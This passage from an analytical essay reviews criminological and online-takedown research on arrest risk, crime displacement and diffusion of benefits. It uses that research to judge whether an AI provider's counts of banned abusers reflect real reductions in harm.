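### Who the police catch

How much of this applies to real abusers depends on how much harder skilled people are to catch. Anthropic's ban totals aren't broken down by skill, so the nearest direct evidence comes from criminology. Such evidence is hard to collect in criminology too, because police records cover only people who were caught.

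*How Long Do Offenders Escape Arrest* (Lammers, Bernasco and Elffers, 2012) used the Dutch DNA database to follow offenders who had never been identified and compare them with offenders whose profiles the police later obtained. When police find biological traces at a crime scene, such as saliva on a cigarette butt, they can add the DNA profile to the database. If traces from two scenes match, the same person was at both, even if nobody knows who it is.

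The researchers used DNA traces loaded between January 2002 and December 2009 and kept only offenders who had left DNA at two or more scenes, which gave them 4,430 people and 14,185 known crimes. At the end of 2009, 2,294 of the offenders were still unidentified. After allowing for those who had only just begun offending, they estimated that about 65 percent would be arrested within eight years of their first trace, and the other 35 percent later or never.

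A statistical model estimated how each characteristic raised or lowered an offender's risk of arrest at a given time. Each additional crime raised the risk by 19 percent. Offenders who stuck to one type of crime had a lower risk than those who mixed types. On a diversity scale from 0 (every crime of the same type) to 1 (no two alike), moving from 0 to 1 multiplied the risk by 2.84. Offenders who specialised in theft had 0.43 times the risk of versatile offenders, and those who specialised in burglary had 0.86 times the risk. The seriousness of the crimes, measured by the maximum prison sentence, made no significant difference.

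Lammers and colleagues used specialisation as a sign of experience, reasoning that people who repeat the same crime get better at it, but they did not measure skill. They acknowledged that versatile offenders might instead get caught because they are chaotic people. The figure of 2.84 exaggerates the differences between real offenders, none of whom scored above 0.8 on the diversity scale. For two offenders 0.24 apart, roughly the standard deviation in the sample, it implies a difference in risk of about 28 percent.

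The invented model assumes a far wider gap. Its provider catches 60 percent of unskilled abusers and 5 percent of skilled ones in a quarter, so at any moment an unskilled abuser is about eighteen times as likely to be caught as a skilled one. If the ratio were 2.84 and the provider still caught 60 percent of the unskilled, it would catch about 28 percent of the skilled. Harm would then fall by 71 percent while bans fell by 93 percent, so the ban count would still overstate the improvement, but by much less.

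The Dutch study may understate the gap because everyone in it had left DNA at two or more crime scenes. The most careful offenders, who leave few or no traces, were missing from the data. However, some of the identified offenders hadn't been caught for any of the crimes in their series. They were linked to old traces after a 2004 law allowed the authorities to collect DNA from people already convicted of something else.

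Offenders who strike in many places also escape the police for longer than those with a small territory, according to *Reizende criminelen langer uit handen van de politie* ("Travelling criminals stay out of police hands longer"; Bernasco and Lammers, 2013), which compared where identified and unidentified offenders had left their DNA. They may cover a wide area as a deliberate precaution, or just because of where they live and work.

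Bouchard and Tremblay (2005), in *Risks of Arrest Across Drug Markets*, estimated the size of the hidden population instead of following its members. They looked at how often the same people reappeared among the 35,297 drug arrests reported in Quebec from 1997 to 1999. The more often police arrest the same people, the smaller the pool of people they have never arrested probably is, and the higher the risk of arrest.

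By this method, sellers ran a much higher risk of arrest than users, and the difference was wider for the more harmful drugs. Among users, marijuana smokers ran the highest risk. Among dealers, those who sold crack and heroin ran a lower risk than those who sold cocaine or marijuana, although Bouchard and Tremblay regarded crack and heroin as more harmful. A count of arrests would therefore give too little weight to dealers in the most damaging markets. But these comparisons are between roles and drugs, not skill levels. Crack and heroin dealers may have been safer because their markets were smaller or because the police were focused on other drugs.

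Ouellet and Bouchard's study comes closer to measuring skill. It uses interviews from 2000 and 2001 with inmates of five federal prisons around Montreal, 172 of whom had committed enough crime for profit to be included. Each man used a calendar to reconstruct the three years before his imprisonment month by month, including his crimes, earnings and arrests. The researchers then measured what they called criminal efficiency, the average amount a man earned per crime, which came to about $245.

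Men who generally earned more per crime were less likely to be arrested in any given month. Men were also less likely to be arrested in months when they earned more per crime than was usual for them. This held after accounting for how many crimes they committed and how much of their activity was in illegal markets such as drug dealing. High earnings per crime may reflect skill at choosing targets or just luck that month.

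If high earners really are better at avoiding arrest, then skill at crime and skill at hiding go together, as the argument about ban counts assumes. However, these earnings are an imperfect measure of harm, because on average 69 percent of the men's monthly crimes were market crimes, in which the money came from willing buyers. Every man in the sample had also ended up in prison, so the study has no data on offenders who avoided it.

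Other researchers have found a weaker or messier link with ability. In *Evading Detection during Adolescence* (2021), a study of first-time offenders, criminal capital (roughly, the experience and contacts that help someone commit crime), intelligence and expectations about the future predicted re-arrest, but parenting and neighbourhood disorder did not. *Differential Cost Avoidance and Successful Criminal Careers* (Kazemian and Le Blanc, 2007) compared what a group of French Canadian men admitted to with official records, accounting for time spent out of prison. It was particularly hard to predict at early ages who would escape the costs of crime. By the men's early thirties, the main predictors included drug use, debts and the use of violence. Drug use and debt reflect how orderly a man's life is more than any technique for hiding, which fits the suspicion of Lammers and colleagues that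 chaotic people get caught.

How often people offend may affect whether they get caught as much as their skill does. Ouellet and Bouchard report a 2010 estimate by Alfred Blumstein and colleagues that frequent offenders are less likely than occasional ones to be arrested for any given crime, but commit so many more crimes that police arrest them more often over a year. From those estimates, Ouellet and Bouchard project 0.35 to 0.66 arrests per year for people who rarely commit assaults and 3.5 or more for those who commit them most often.

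The Dutch finding that each extra crime raised the risk by 19 percent supports the same conclusion. An abuser who is hard to detect in any single conversation but uses a model thousands of times a day may therefore lose the account sooner than a clumsy one who tries something once and leaves. Premise 1 holds only if skilled abusers are harder to catch each time by enough to outweigh any greater use they make of the model.

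## Whether police crackdowns move crime or reduce it

Premise 2 begins with the claim that some of the abusers a provider removes go elsewhere instead of stopping. Criminologists have debated the same claim about ordinary crime for decades. If burglars move to the next street when the police arrive, extra patrols only change which households are burgled. Researchers have looked for this effect in more than a hundred evaluations and have usually found that less crime moved than stopped.

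### Kinds of displacement

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five ways in which crime can shift when someone makes it harder to commit. Later writers added a sixth, in which different people commit the crime.

- Place: when Mexico stepped up enforcement against drug trafficking, traffickers moved to nearby municipalities.
- Time: several prostitutes in Jersey City, New Jersey, began working very late at night or very early in the morning to avoid patrols.
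- Target: a burglar who finds a new alarm on one house breaks into another without one.
- Method: robbers who came up against new security barriers tried sledgehammers.
- Offence: pickpockets who can't work a busy square because of patrols take up shoplifting.
- Offender: a new dealer takes over the customers of one whom the police have arrested.

The robbers with sledgehammers had little success, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guides for the police. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) uses the example of a pickpocket to explain why such shifts are hard to detect. The new thefts may fall outside the district or type of crime that a police unit is working on.

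Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, counts only the first five kinds as displacement. He calls the sixth replacement, because he reserves the other term for changes offenders make to keep offending. He also points out that displacement can leave people better off. If a project prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 in another, there are still 50 fewer crimes.

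### The opposite of displacement

In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd introduced the term "diffusion of benefits" for falls in crime beyond the places, people, offences or times that a measure targets. Other researchers had already noticed such falls, usually by chance while studying something else, and called them "halo" or "free rider" effects.

In one of their examples, vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England, although only two of the buses carried working cameras and three more carried dummies. Staff had shown one of the camera buses at local schools, and the cameras had helped to catch some young vandals. Children knew that some buses had cameras but not which ones.

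Clarke and Weisburd called this deterrence, because the children overestimated their risk of getting caught. They thought a second process, discouragement, could have the same effect without fear of arrest. On a British public housing estate, workers removed coin-fed gas and electricity meters from homes that burglars had robbed. Burglary fell across the estate, including in homes that still had the meters. Burglars could no longer count on finding a box of cash, so breaking in was less worth the effort.

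Crime prevention can also reduce crime in places it doesn't cover. After an English university installed cameras covering all but one of its car parks, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 incidents in a year to 65, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports. The fall was just as large in the car park that the cameras didn't cover.

### A review of 102 evaluations

Examples like these could be lucky cases. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with locks or cameras. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or diffusion. Of these, 26 percent showed signs of displacement and 27 percent showed signs of diffusion. Guerette's police guide breaks down 572 of the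 checks by kind.

| What might have changed | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Place is the only row in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other 300 checks combined, researchers saw displacement 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. The overall tie therefore depends on place, the kind of movement researchers have studied most. AI abusers who open a new account or reword their requests are changing their method, which researchers have checked only 49 times.

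The 26 percent figure is the share of checks that showed signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. To estimate how much crime moved, researchers need a comparison with an area that the measure couldn't have affected. Suppose a town has 200 burglaries a year in a target area, 200 in the streets around it and 1,000 in a distant control area. After a crackdown, the counts are 100, 220 and 900. The target area lost 100 burglaries and its surroundings gained 20, so it looks as though a fifth of the crime moved. But burglary fell by 10 percent in the control area, so without the crackdown there would probably have been 180 burglaries in each of the other two areas. On that estimate, the crackdown removed 80 burglaries from the target area and added 40 around it, so half of the crime moved.

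Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had the data for a net estimate of this kind. When crime moved to surrounding areas, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the target area. Guerette also cites two older reviews. In 1993 John Eck found little or no displacement in 30 of 33 studies. In 1994 Hesseling found none in 40 percent of 55 studies, so most showed at least some.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges in *Appendix A* that many of the 102 evaluations had designs too weak for a confident verdict. Guerette and Bowers also left out studies of targeted police tactics, so their results can't settle what happens after a police crackdown. In one respect, this omission makes their results more relevant to AI companies, which can't arrest anybody but can make abuse more difficult. In a particularly similar case from Guerette's guide, new identification procedures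 in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no evidence that the fraudsters had switched to other likely crimes.

### A crackdown in Jersey City

Most researchers had looked for displacement, the movement of crime to other places, only as an afterthought. *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006), by Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, reports an experiment designed to test for it. They summarised the work in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010).

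The police cracked down on two small areas of Jersey City, one known for street prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. They put two full-time officers into the prostitution area and ran seven operations in which policewomen posed as prostitutes to arrest customers. They raised the number of officers in the drug area from two to nine, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. The researchers marked out two rings of streets around each area, one next to it and one slightly further away. The police gave the rings no extra attention, and officers who made an arrest there had to justify it.

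The researchers used trained observers instead of police records. Twelve observers made more than 6,000 20-minute visits to single blocks and noted what they saw. In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70 percent, from about three incidents per visit to one. In the surrounding rings, after an adjustment for citywide trends, it fell by 38 to 64 percent depending on the period. Drug activity fell by 55 percent in the drug area in the first month. It also fell in the rings around that area, but it had been rare enough there that the drop could have been chance.

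The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested in the two areas. Only three prostitutes and six people from the drug area said they had moved their business. Dealers feared violence if they set up in someone else's territory, and one said of other areas, "it ain't your turf." Most offenders also lived nearby and felt safer among people they knew.

These interviews probably understate movement, since people who had already left the target area were less likely to be arrested there. They also showed that offenders commonly stayed where they were and changed their methods. Some prostitutes began arranging to meet clients in advance to keep off the street, which observers would have recorded as a fall in prostitution. Weisburd and colleagues thought such changes might still help residents and probably reduced total crime. But part of the fall in visible prostitution may have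 come from prostitutes who were still working, just as a ban count can fall because abusers hide better.

### Reviews of hot spots policing

Hot spots policing concentrates officers on small areas with a lot of crime, such as a block or a street corner. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of it, 27 of them randomised experiments, in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*. In 62 of the studies' 78 tests, researchers reported a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder. Where they measured effects on the surrounding area, the benefits tended to spread there.

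Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, re-analysed 53 of these studies with a statistic better suited to counts of crimes. They estimated an average reduction of 16 percent, about twice what the earlier method had implied. The reduction was 12 percent in randomised experiments and 21 percent in weaker designs. In 26 tests of effects on surrounding areas, they found no significant displacement. On average, crime near the targeted places fell slightly relative to crime near the control places, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.089).

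Results from larger areas are similar. Guerette describes an evaluation of New Deal for Communities, a British programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, that examined 383 zones around the neighbourhoods the programme covered. Crime fell in a way that suggested diffusion in 23 percent of the zones, rose in a way that suggested displacement in 2 percent, and showed neither pattern in the other 75 percent. Researchers have found that crime usually falls after interventions in areas bigger than a hot spot, with no significant displacement or diffusion on average.

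### A less favourable result in Bogotá

The biggest experiment had the opposite result. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city of Bogotá on 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. They randomly assigned segments to extra police patrols, better city services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. For eight months, police increased their time on 756 of the segments from 92 minutes a day per segment to about 169, without the city hiring new officers. The researchers looked for effects on nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 metres.

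They estimated that the measures prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. Small increases on thousands of nearby streets added up to far more, so reported crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800 offences, or 2 percent. The estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero, but a large benefit is very unlikely. The journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), ruled out a total reduction of more than 2 percent.

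The researchers estimated that property crimes rose by 990 over the eight months and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. One explanation they offer is that a thief who sees a patrol still wants money and goes elsewhere, while someone about to start a fight may calm down. Other offenders they mention with lasting motives are the Mexican traffickers who moved to other municipalities and drunk drivers in India who took different routes when the police set up checkpoints.

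Blattman and colleagues also argued that earlier studies were too small to detect displacement reliably. The median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some researchers looked for displacement only one or two blocks away. Among nine of the better studies, they counted six with signs of diffusion and three with signs of displacement. That favours diffusion, but nine studies are too few to rule out substantial displacement.

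One city's results don't overturn the reviews, and more police time on a street may have different effects in Bogotá than in an American city. But the difference between property and violent crime matters for AI misuse, because fraud, hacking for profit and paid propaganda all take planning, and the people behind them still want the money after a ban. Most studies of hot spots policing cover a mixture of offences, so their average may understate how often such offenders move elsewhere.

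### How crackdowns wear off

Even a crackdown that doesn't move crime may have only a temporary effect. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman described two ways the effect fades. During a crackdown, offenders at first overestimate the risk of being caught, then learn that the police miss a lot and start again. After it ends, offenders gradually realise that the extra officers have gone. Sherman suggested short crackdowns that rotate unpredictably from place to place, so that police leave before the effect wears off and benefit from the deterrence that remains.

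*Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) examines whether the effects of police patrols in Philadelphia faded during the patrols and whether they lasted afterward. In 2009, the city sent 240 newly trained officers to patrol 60 violent places on foot, some for 22 weeks and others for 12. An earlier evaluation had found that violent crime fell by 23 percent compared with control areas, and that some crime had moved nearby. Sorg and colleagues found that the 22-week patrols lost some of their effect while they were still running, but the 12-week patrols did not. Once the patrols ended, the targeted places did no better than the controls.

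The displacement also faded within three months of the experiment's end. Sorg and colleagues thought offenders who had moved away might have returned to their old areas.

A provider might see the same pattern after introducing a new classifier. Abusers who don't know what it detects may stay away, then return when word spreads about what it misses. A low ban total for one half-year may therefore mean that abusers have quit or that they are waiting. Because a provider doesn't have to withdraw a classifier the way a police force withdraws officers, deterrence is more likely to fade while the classifier is running than after it is removed.

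### How much of this applies to AI services

The evidence contradicts the view that enforcement only moves crime, and it suggests that displacement usually cancels only part of the benefit. This is compatible with premise 2, which says only that some abusers move. Even a partial loss could matter. In the first invented example, bans fell by 65 percent and harm on the service by 28 percent. If half of the people who left did just as much harm on a rival service, total harm would fall by only 14 percent.

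The figure of half is invented, and may be too low for AI services because switching between them is easier than moving between neighbourhoods. In Jersey City, offenders stayed because they lived nearby, had regular customers and feared rival dealers. None of this keeps a fraudster on a particular chatbot. He can open an account elsewhere in a few minutes, and much of what he has learned about writing prompts will still be useful. The new service may require a phone number or payment card, or have a weaker model, and someone who has built software around one company's API may have to rewrite part of it. These obstacles are weaker deterrents than the risk of being shot by a rival dealer.

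In Germany, a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets cut motorcycle theft, and few thieves turned to cars or bicycles instead. Clarke and Weisburd suggested that neither offered the same thrill, and that cars were harder to steal. On this reasoning, how much crime moves elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are. Someone who wants fluent scam messages in Indonesian can get them from several companies' models, but someone who needs the most capable model for a difficult piece of hacking has far fewer alternatives.

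Guerette argues that career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to move after a crackdown, while opportunists tend to give up. After police closed a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade because they had taken it up only as an easy way to earn money. Guerette warns that most of these ideas remain untested. If he is right about who moves, displacement adds to the selection that bans already cause, because casual abusers quit and committed ones move to another service.

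Researchers who study street crime can also guess where offenders would go. They search the next few blocks, on the theory that people prefer familiar ground. Researchers who study AI misuse have no equivalent place to look for a banned ChatGPT user. Ken Pease, a British criminologist quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, pointed out that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and others to drug dealing, the increases would be lost among ordinary changes in crime rates, and "even total displacement would be undetectable." Banned abusers who scatter across a dozen services would be just as hard to find.

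Most of the hot-spot evidence also rests on official data. The review by Braga and colleagues included only studies that compared official measures of crime, such as recorded incidents or emergency calls. Guerette accepts that the research may undercount displacement, because offenders can move to places without data or switch to crimes that victims seldom report, such as shoplifting, or that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Blattman and colleagues surveyed about 24,000 residents of Bogotá and found no sign that extra policing had changed people's willingness to report crime. AI companies have no similar survey for checking their misuse figures.

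Diffusion could also happen between AI companies. After phone companies in parts of New Jersey introduced Caller ID, annoying calls fell by about 20 percent, though only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device and callers couldn't tell who they were. Similarly, an abuser who reads that AI companies share intelligence may not know which of them are watching, and may stop using all of them. But the abuser can open a throwaway account and see whether it survives, which is safer than calling a stranger to find out whether they have Caller ID. Banning accounts weeks after the offence instead of at once makes this test slower and less informative.

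## What followed crackdowns on online crime and online communities

Crackdowns on online services are the closest precedent for bans by AI companies, because customers of a closed criminal website can switch to another service about as easily as a banned chatbot user can. These crackdowns are also easier for outsiders to study than AI bans, since researchers can count attacks, sales or posts on many sites at once.

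### Attacks for hire

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need almost no technical skill. Many are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of police action with two sets of figures. One came from honeypots, decoy machines that record the victim when a booter tries to bounce traffic off them. The other came from the running totals of attacks that booters display on their own sites to attract customers. Honeypots record attacks whichever booter sold them, so they can still count a customer's attacks after the customer switches booters.

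The researchers fitted a model to the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and seasonal changes, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below its prediction. They found five, each close to a known event. After HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for booters in October 2016, attacks ran 30 percent below the prediction for 13 weeks. When police took down a single large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 percent for only three weeks. In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, and attacks fell by 32 percent for ten weeks.

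Collier and colleagues found the dips in attacks first and then matched them to events, so they may have credited the police with falls that had another cause. They acknowledged this, but pointed to differences between countries as evidence for their explanation. After the Webstresser arrests, for example, attacks on the United States and several European countries clearly fell, while attacks on Russia did not change significantly. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

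The December 2018 operation also closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the business as the market recovered. In March 2019 one of the closed booters returned under a similar name, and attacks began to rise again in the booters' own figures, while the honeypot count stayed roughly flat. Collier and colleagues believed, from their separate research on booter communities, that attackers were switching to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that send traffic straight to the victim. Honeypots can't detect those attacks, so anyone relying on them alone would have concluded that the crackdown was still working.

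*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using five months of traffic data from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary fall in attacks, and one booter soon resumed service at a new address.

### The larger takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 police in several countries seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized 11, nine of which they had seized before. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good data, because the police redirected visitors from the seized addresses to a page that the researchers ran. The researchers could therefore compare visits to the booters with four separate counts of attacks, two of them from honeypots.

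After the first wave, attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks and then recovered. Vu and colleagues thought even this might overstate the effect of the police action, since attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. The second wave had no measurable effect.

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. Visits were still low when attacks were back to normal, so someone who tracked only the seized booters and their new sites would have seen a large, lasting drop. Vu and colleagues suggested that new booters had captured the customers, or that attackers had changed services or methods.

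Most of the 23 booters that never returned closed without an announcement, but the operators of two openly gave up and advertised their source code or looked for freelance programming work. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves but, unlike in 2018, did not take over the business of those that had closed. Vu and colleagues suspected that takedowns may push out only "weakly-enrolled players", which is close to premise 1. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours.

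The selection was among booter operators, though, and it is less clear that it happened among customers. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Customers were careless about hiding themselves, yet demand for attacks came back in six weeks. They needed no skill to return because the operators who remained and those who joined adapted for them. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized booter also visited another, so many customers already knew where else to look.

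Small obstacles can still discourage casual customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to a booter called vDOS, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. They also describe a campaign from December 2017 to June 2018 in which Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that attacks are illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues thought the adverts had kept new people from starting, but had little evidence that they changed the behaviour of existing customers.

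### Drug markets on the dark web

Dark-web markets are shopping sites that customers reach through Tor. Most of the trade is in drugs, and buyers pay in cryptocurrency. They usually leave feedback, so researchers can use it as a rough count of sales.

In November 2014, police from 16 European countries and the United States closed several online drug markets in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road 2, Cloud Nine and Hydra. Two other large markets, Agora and Evolution, stayed open. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed these five markets using copies of their pages that an independent researcher saved between January 2014 and March 2015. They grouped dealers by where they had sold in the five weeks before the operation, then checked how many were selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

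| Where dealers sold before the operation | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

On these figures, closing a market got rid of more than nine in ten of the dealers who depended on it. Sales also fell on Agora and Evolution, a case of diffusion of benefits, but only for nine weeks. By early 2015 sales had passed their old level, and Décary-Hétu and Giommoni estimated that two months after the operation they were about twice as high as before it. The number of active dealers had almost returned to its peak.

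If so few dealers moved, either new ones replaced them or many of the old ones came back under new names. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it matched dealers by name, allowing only for small changes in spelling. Its data were also patchy, with four snapshots in some weeks and none in others, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on long-term trends without testing whether the changes were statistically significant.

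Buyers stayed and adapted too. The average dealer's share of sales on Agora and Evolution had been shrinking as more dealers joined, but it stopped shrinking after the operation. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni took this as a sign that buyers were turning to fewer, more trusted dealers, much as Texas dealers in the 1980s drew closer together when police began using informers.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* uses almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. It reports that the number of sellers fell by 627 after Operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution, by then the biggest market, closed. The count covers seller names across all 39 markets, so it would still include someone who reopened on another of them under a new name. The losses are therefore hard to explain by name changes alone.

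### Sellers who changed their identities

In July 2017, police tried to make it risky for users of a closed online market to move to another. The FBI took down AlphaBay, then one of the leading markets, and kept quiet about it. Many of its users moved to a smaller rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, switched off the encryption of private messages and collected addresses, then closed it and announced what they had done.

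van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined the 220 sellers who registered that July and August on the forum of Dream Market, which became the largest market. They looked up each seller in a search engine that linked accounts on different markets by username or by PGP key, a code that lets a seller prove who they are. Half had previously sold on AlphaBay, 2 percent on Hansa and 8 percent on both. The other 40 percent had no traceable past.

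Of the 131 sellers with a traceable past, 66 percent had kept both their name and their key, 20 percent had changed only the key, 8 percent only the name, and 6 percent both. Researchers could still identify this last group through slips such as registering a new key with an old email address. Sellers who changed both and made no slip would be among the 40 percent who looked new.

The number of apparently new sellers on Dream Market began to rise around 22 July, just after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa. Van Wegberg and Verburgh took this as evidence that frightened sellers were starting again with new identities. That is plausible, but they had no figure for how many sellers would look new in an ordinary month. Hansa was also a small market, so few of its sellers would have turned up on Dream Market even if none had been afraid. The search engine they used has since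 closed, so nobody can repeat the analysis in the same way.

A drug dealer who changes identity loses months or years of good reviews. AI users have no reviews to lose, so a banned abuser loses much less by starting again under another name. If a third of the traceable dealers gave up a name or key despite that loss, the share of banned AI abusers who change their details could be much higher.

Dark-web markets have persisted through a decade of crackdowns. When European police closed one called Archetyp in June 2025, it had over half a million active users and more than 17,000 listings, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

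### Communities banned from Reddit

Like an AI provider, a platform that bans an online community can remove people only from its own service. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two groups that left Reddit for their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who say they can't find a partner, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

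"Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?" estimates how far activity dropped, compared with the earlier trend, when two Reddit communities moved to their own websites. Daily posts fell by 55 percent of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and by 73 percent for r/Incels, and far fewer newcomers joined.

The raw totals for the two periods suggest a smaller effect on the amount of posting.

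| | Posts in the 120 days before | Posts in the 120 days after | People posting before | People posting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 80,002 | 38,510 |
| r/Incels | 358,000 | 411,000 | 18,088 | 2,270 |

After the move, the Donald group wrote only 10 percent fewer posts in total than before, and the Incels group wrote 15 percent more with an eighth as many people. These totals differ from the estimated drops for several reasons. The estimates exclude the 15 days on either side of the move, and they compare the Incels group with the size it might have reached had it kept growing. Posting on the Donald site also rose sharply after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Some days of Reddit data are missing, so the totals for the earlier period are a little too low. Even so, most of the posting continued although most of the people left.

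Posts per person rose because the heaviest users were the most likely to move, even though most of them posted less afterward. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for people who had used the same username on Reddit and on their community's new site, and found 8,651 from the Donald group and 286 from the Incels group. While still on Reddit, these people had averaged 127 and 320 posts over the 120 days, compared with 37 and 20 for all members. After moving, the typical user posted about 43 percent less in the Donald group and 31 percent less in the Incels group.

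Hostility was harder to judge. The researchers used software to score posts that mentioned each group's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism. In the Donald group, the share of those posts that scored as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42 percent increase. In the Incels group, the share didn't change significantly. Members of both groups also mentioned their targets less often, so the number of toxic posts may not have risen even where the share did.

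### Other bans and removals

Casual users also left a harassment forum at a higher rate than core members after technology companies tried to force it offline in late 2022. According to HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities*, about 87 percent of casual users left but half of the core members stayed. Core members were therefore almost four times as likely to stay, a faster shift toward core members than the two-group model, which uses invented numbers, produces in a quarter. Total activity halved. Many newcomers joined during the disruption and became increasingly toxic in their first few weeks.

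Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used two panels totalling 112,705 Americans whose browsing a company already tracked. Unlike most researchers, the team could therefore see what the same people did on other sites. Growth on other fringe sites almost exactly offset the fall on Parler, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. This is the clearest case of complete displacement in the research on online bans. Gab and Rumble were already running and offered a similar service, so moving took little effort.

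Facebook's removals of hate organisations had a better result, at least on Facebook. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023), both employees of Facebook's parent company Meta, studied six occasions when the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the removed members' posts. Because the removals happened on different dates, they could compare the audiences of organisations that had just lost their core members with the audiences of organisations that hadn't yet.

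The average number of hateful items each person saw per day fell by nearly 0.5, from 4.9. Part of this drop came from seeing less hateful content from people who had not been banned. Those who had followed the organisations most closely initially viewed and posted more hateful material, but this backlash reversed within two months.

Thomas and Wahedi had no data on what the hate organisations' audiences did on other services. They also measured hate with Facebook's own classifier, which would miss anyone who learned to phrase the same views in ways it didn't recognise. Still, the people who had rarely looked at the organisations' posts changed the most, and they are the least likely to have searched for the organisations elsewhere. Thomas and Wahedi argued that these are the people a hate organisation most needs to reach to grow.

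Groups may also recover faster when they have warning of a crackdown. ADL (2023), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, studied four extremist websites that lost hosting or other technical services. The sites' popularity fell immediately. It recovered more slowly when the loss was unexpected, and in some cases it never recovered. The moderators of r/The_Donald had set up a backup site in 2019, months before Reddit restricted them.

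Researchers still disagree about whether bans work, as *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) notes. Part of the problem is what researchers count. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) criticises earlier studies for counting posts but not how many people saw them, and for leaving out some of the places banned users might go. It found that banning influencers did reduce the total attention they received.

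### Where a count on one service would have misled

The table compares what happened across all the services that researchers could observe.

| Case | Total activity | Those who remained | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booters, December 2018 | Attacks 32% below prediction | One booter reached about 60% of the market | About 10 weeks |
| Booters, December 2022 | Attacks down 20–40% | Half of the seized booters returned, with 80–90% fewer visits | About 6 weeks |
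| Booters, May 2023 | No measurable change | All seized booters returned | None needed |
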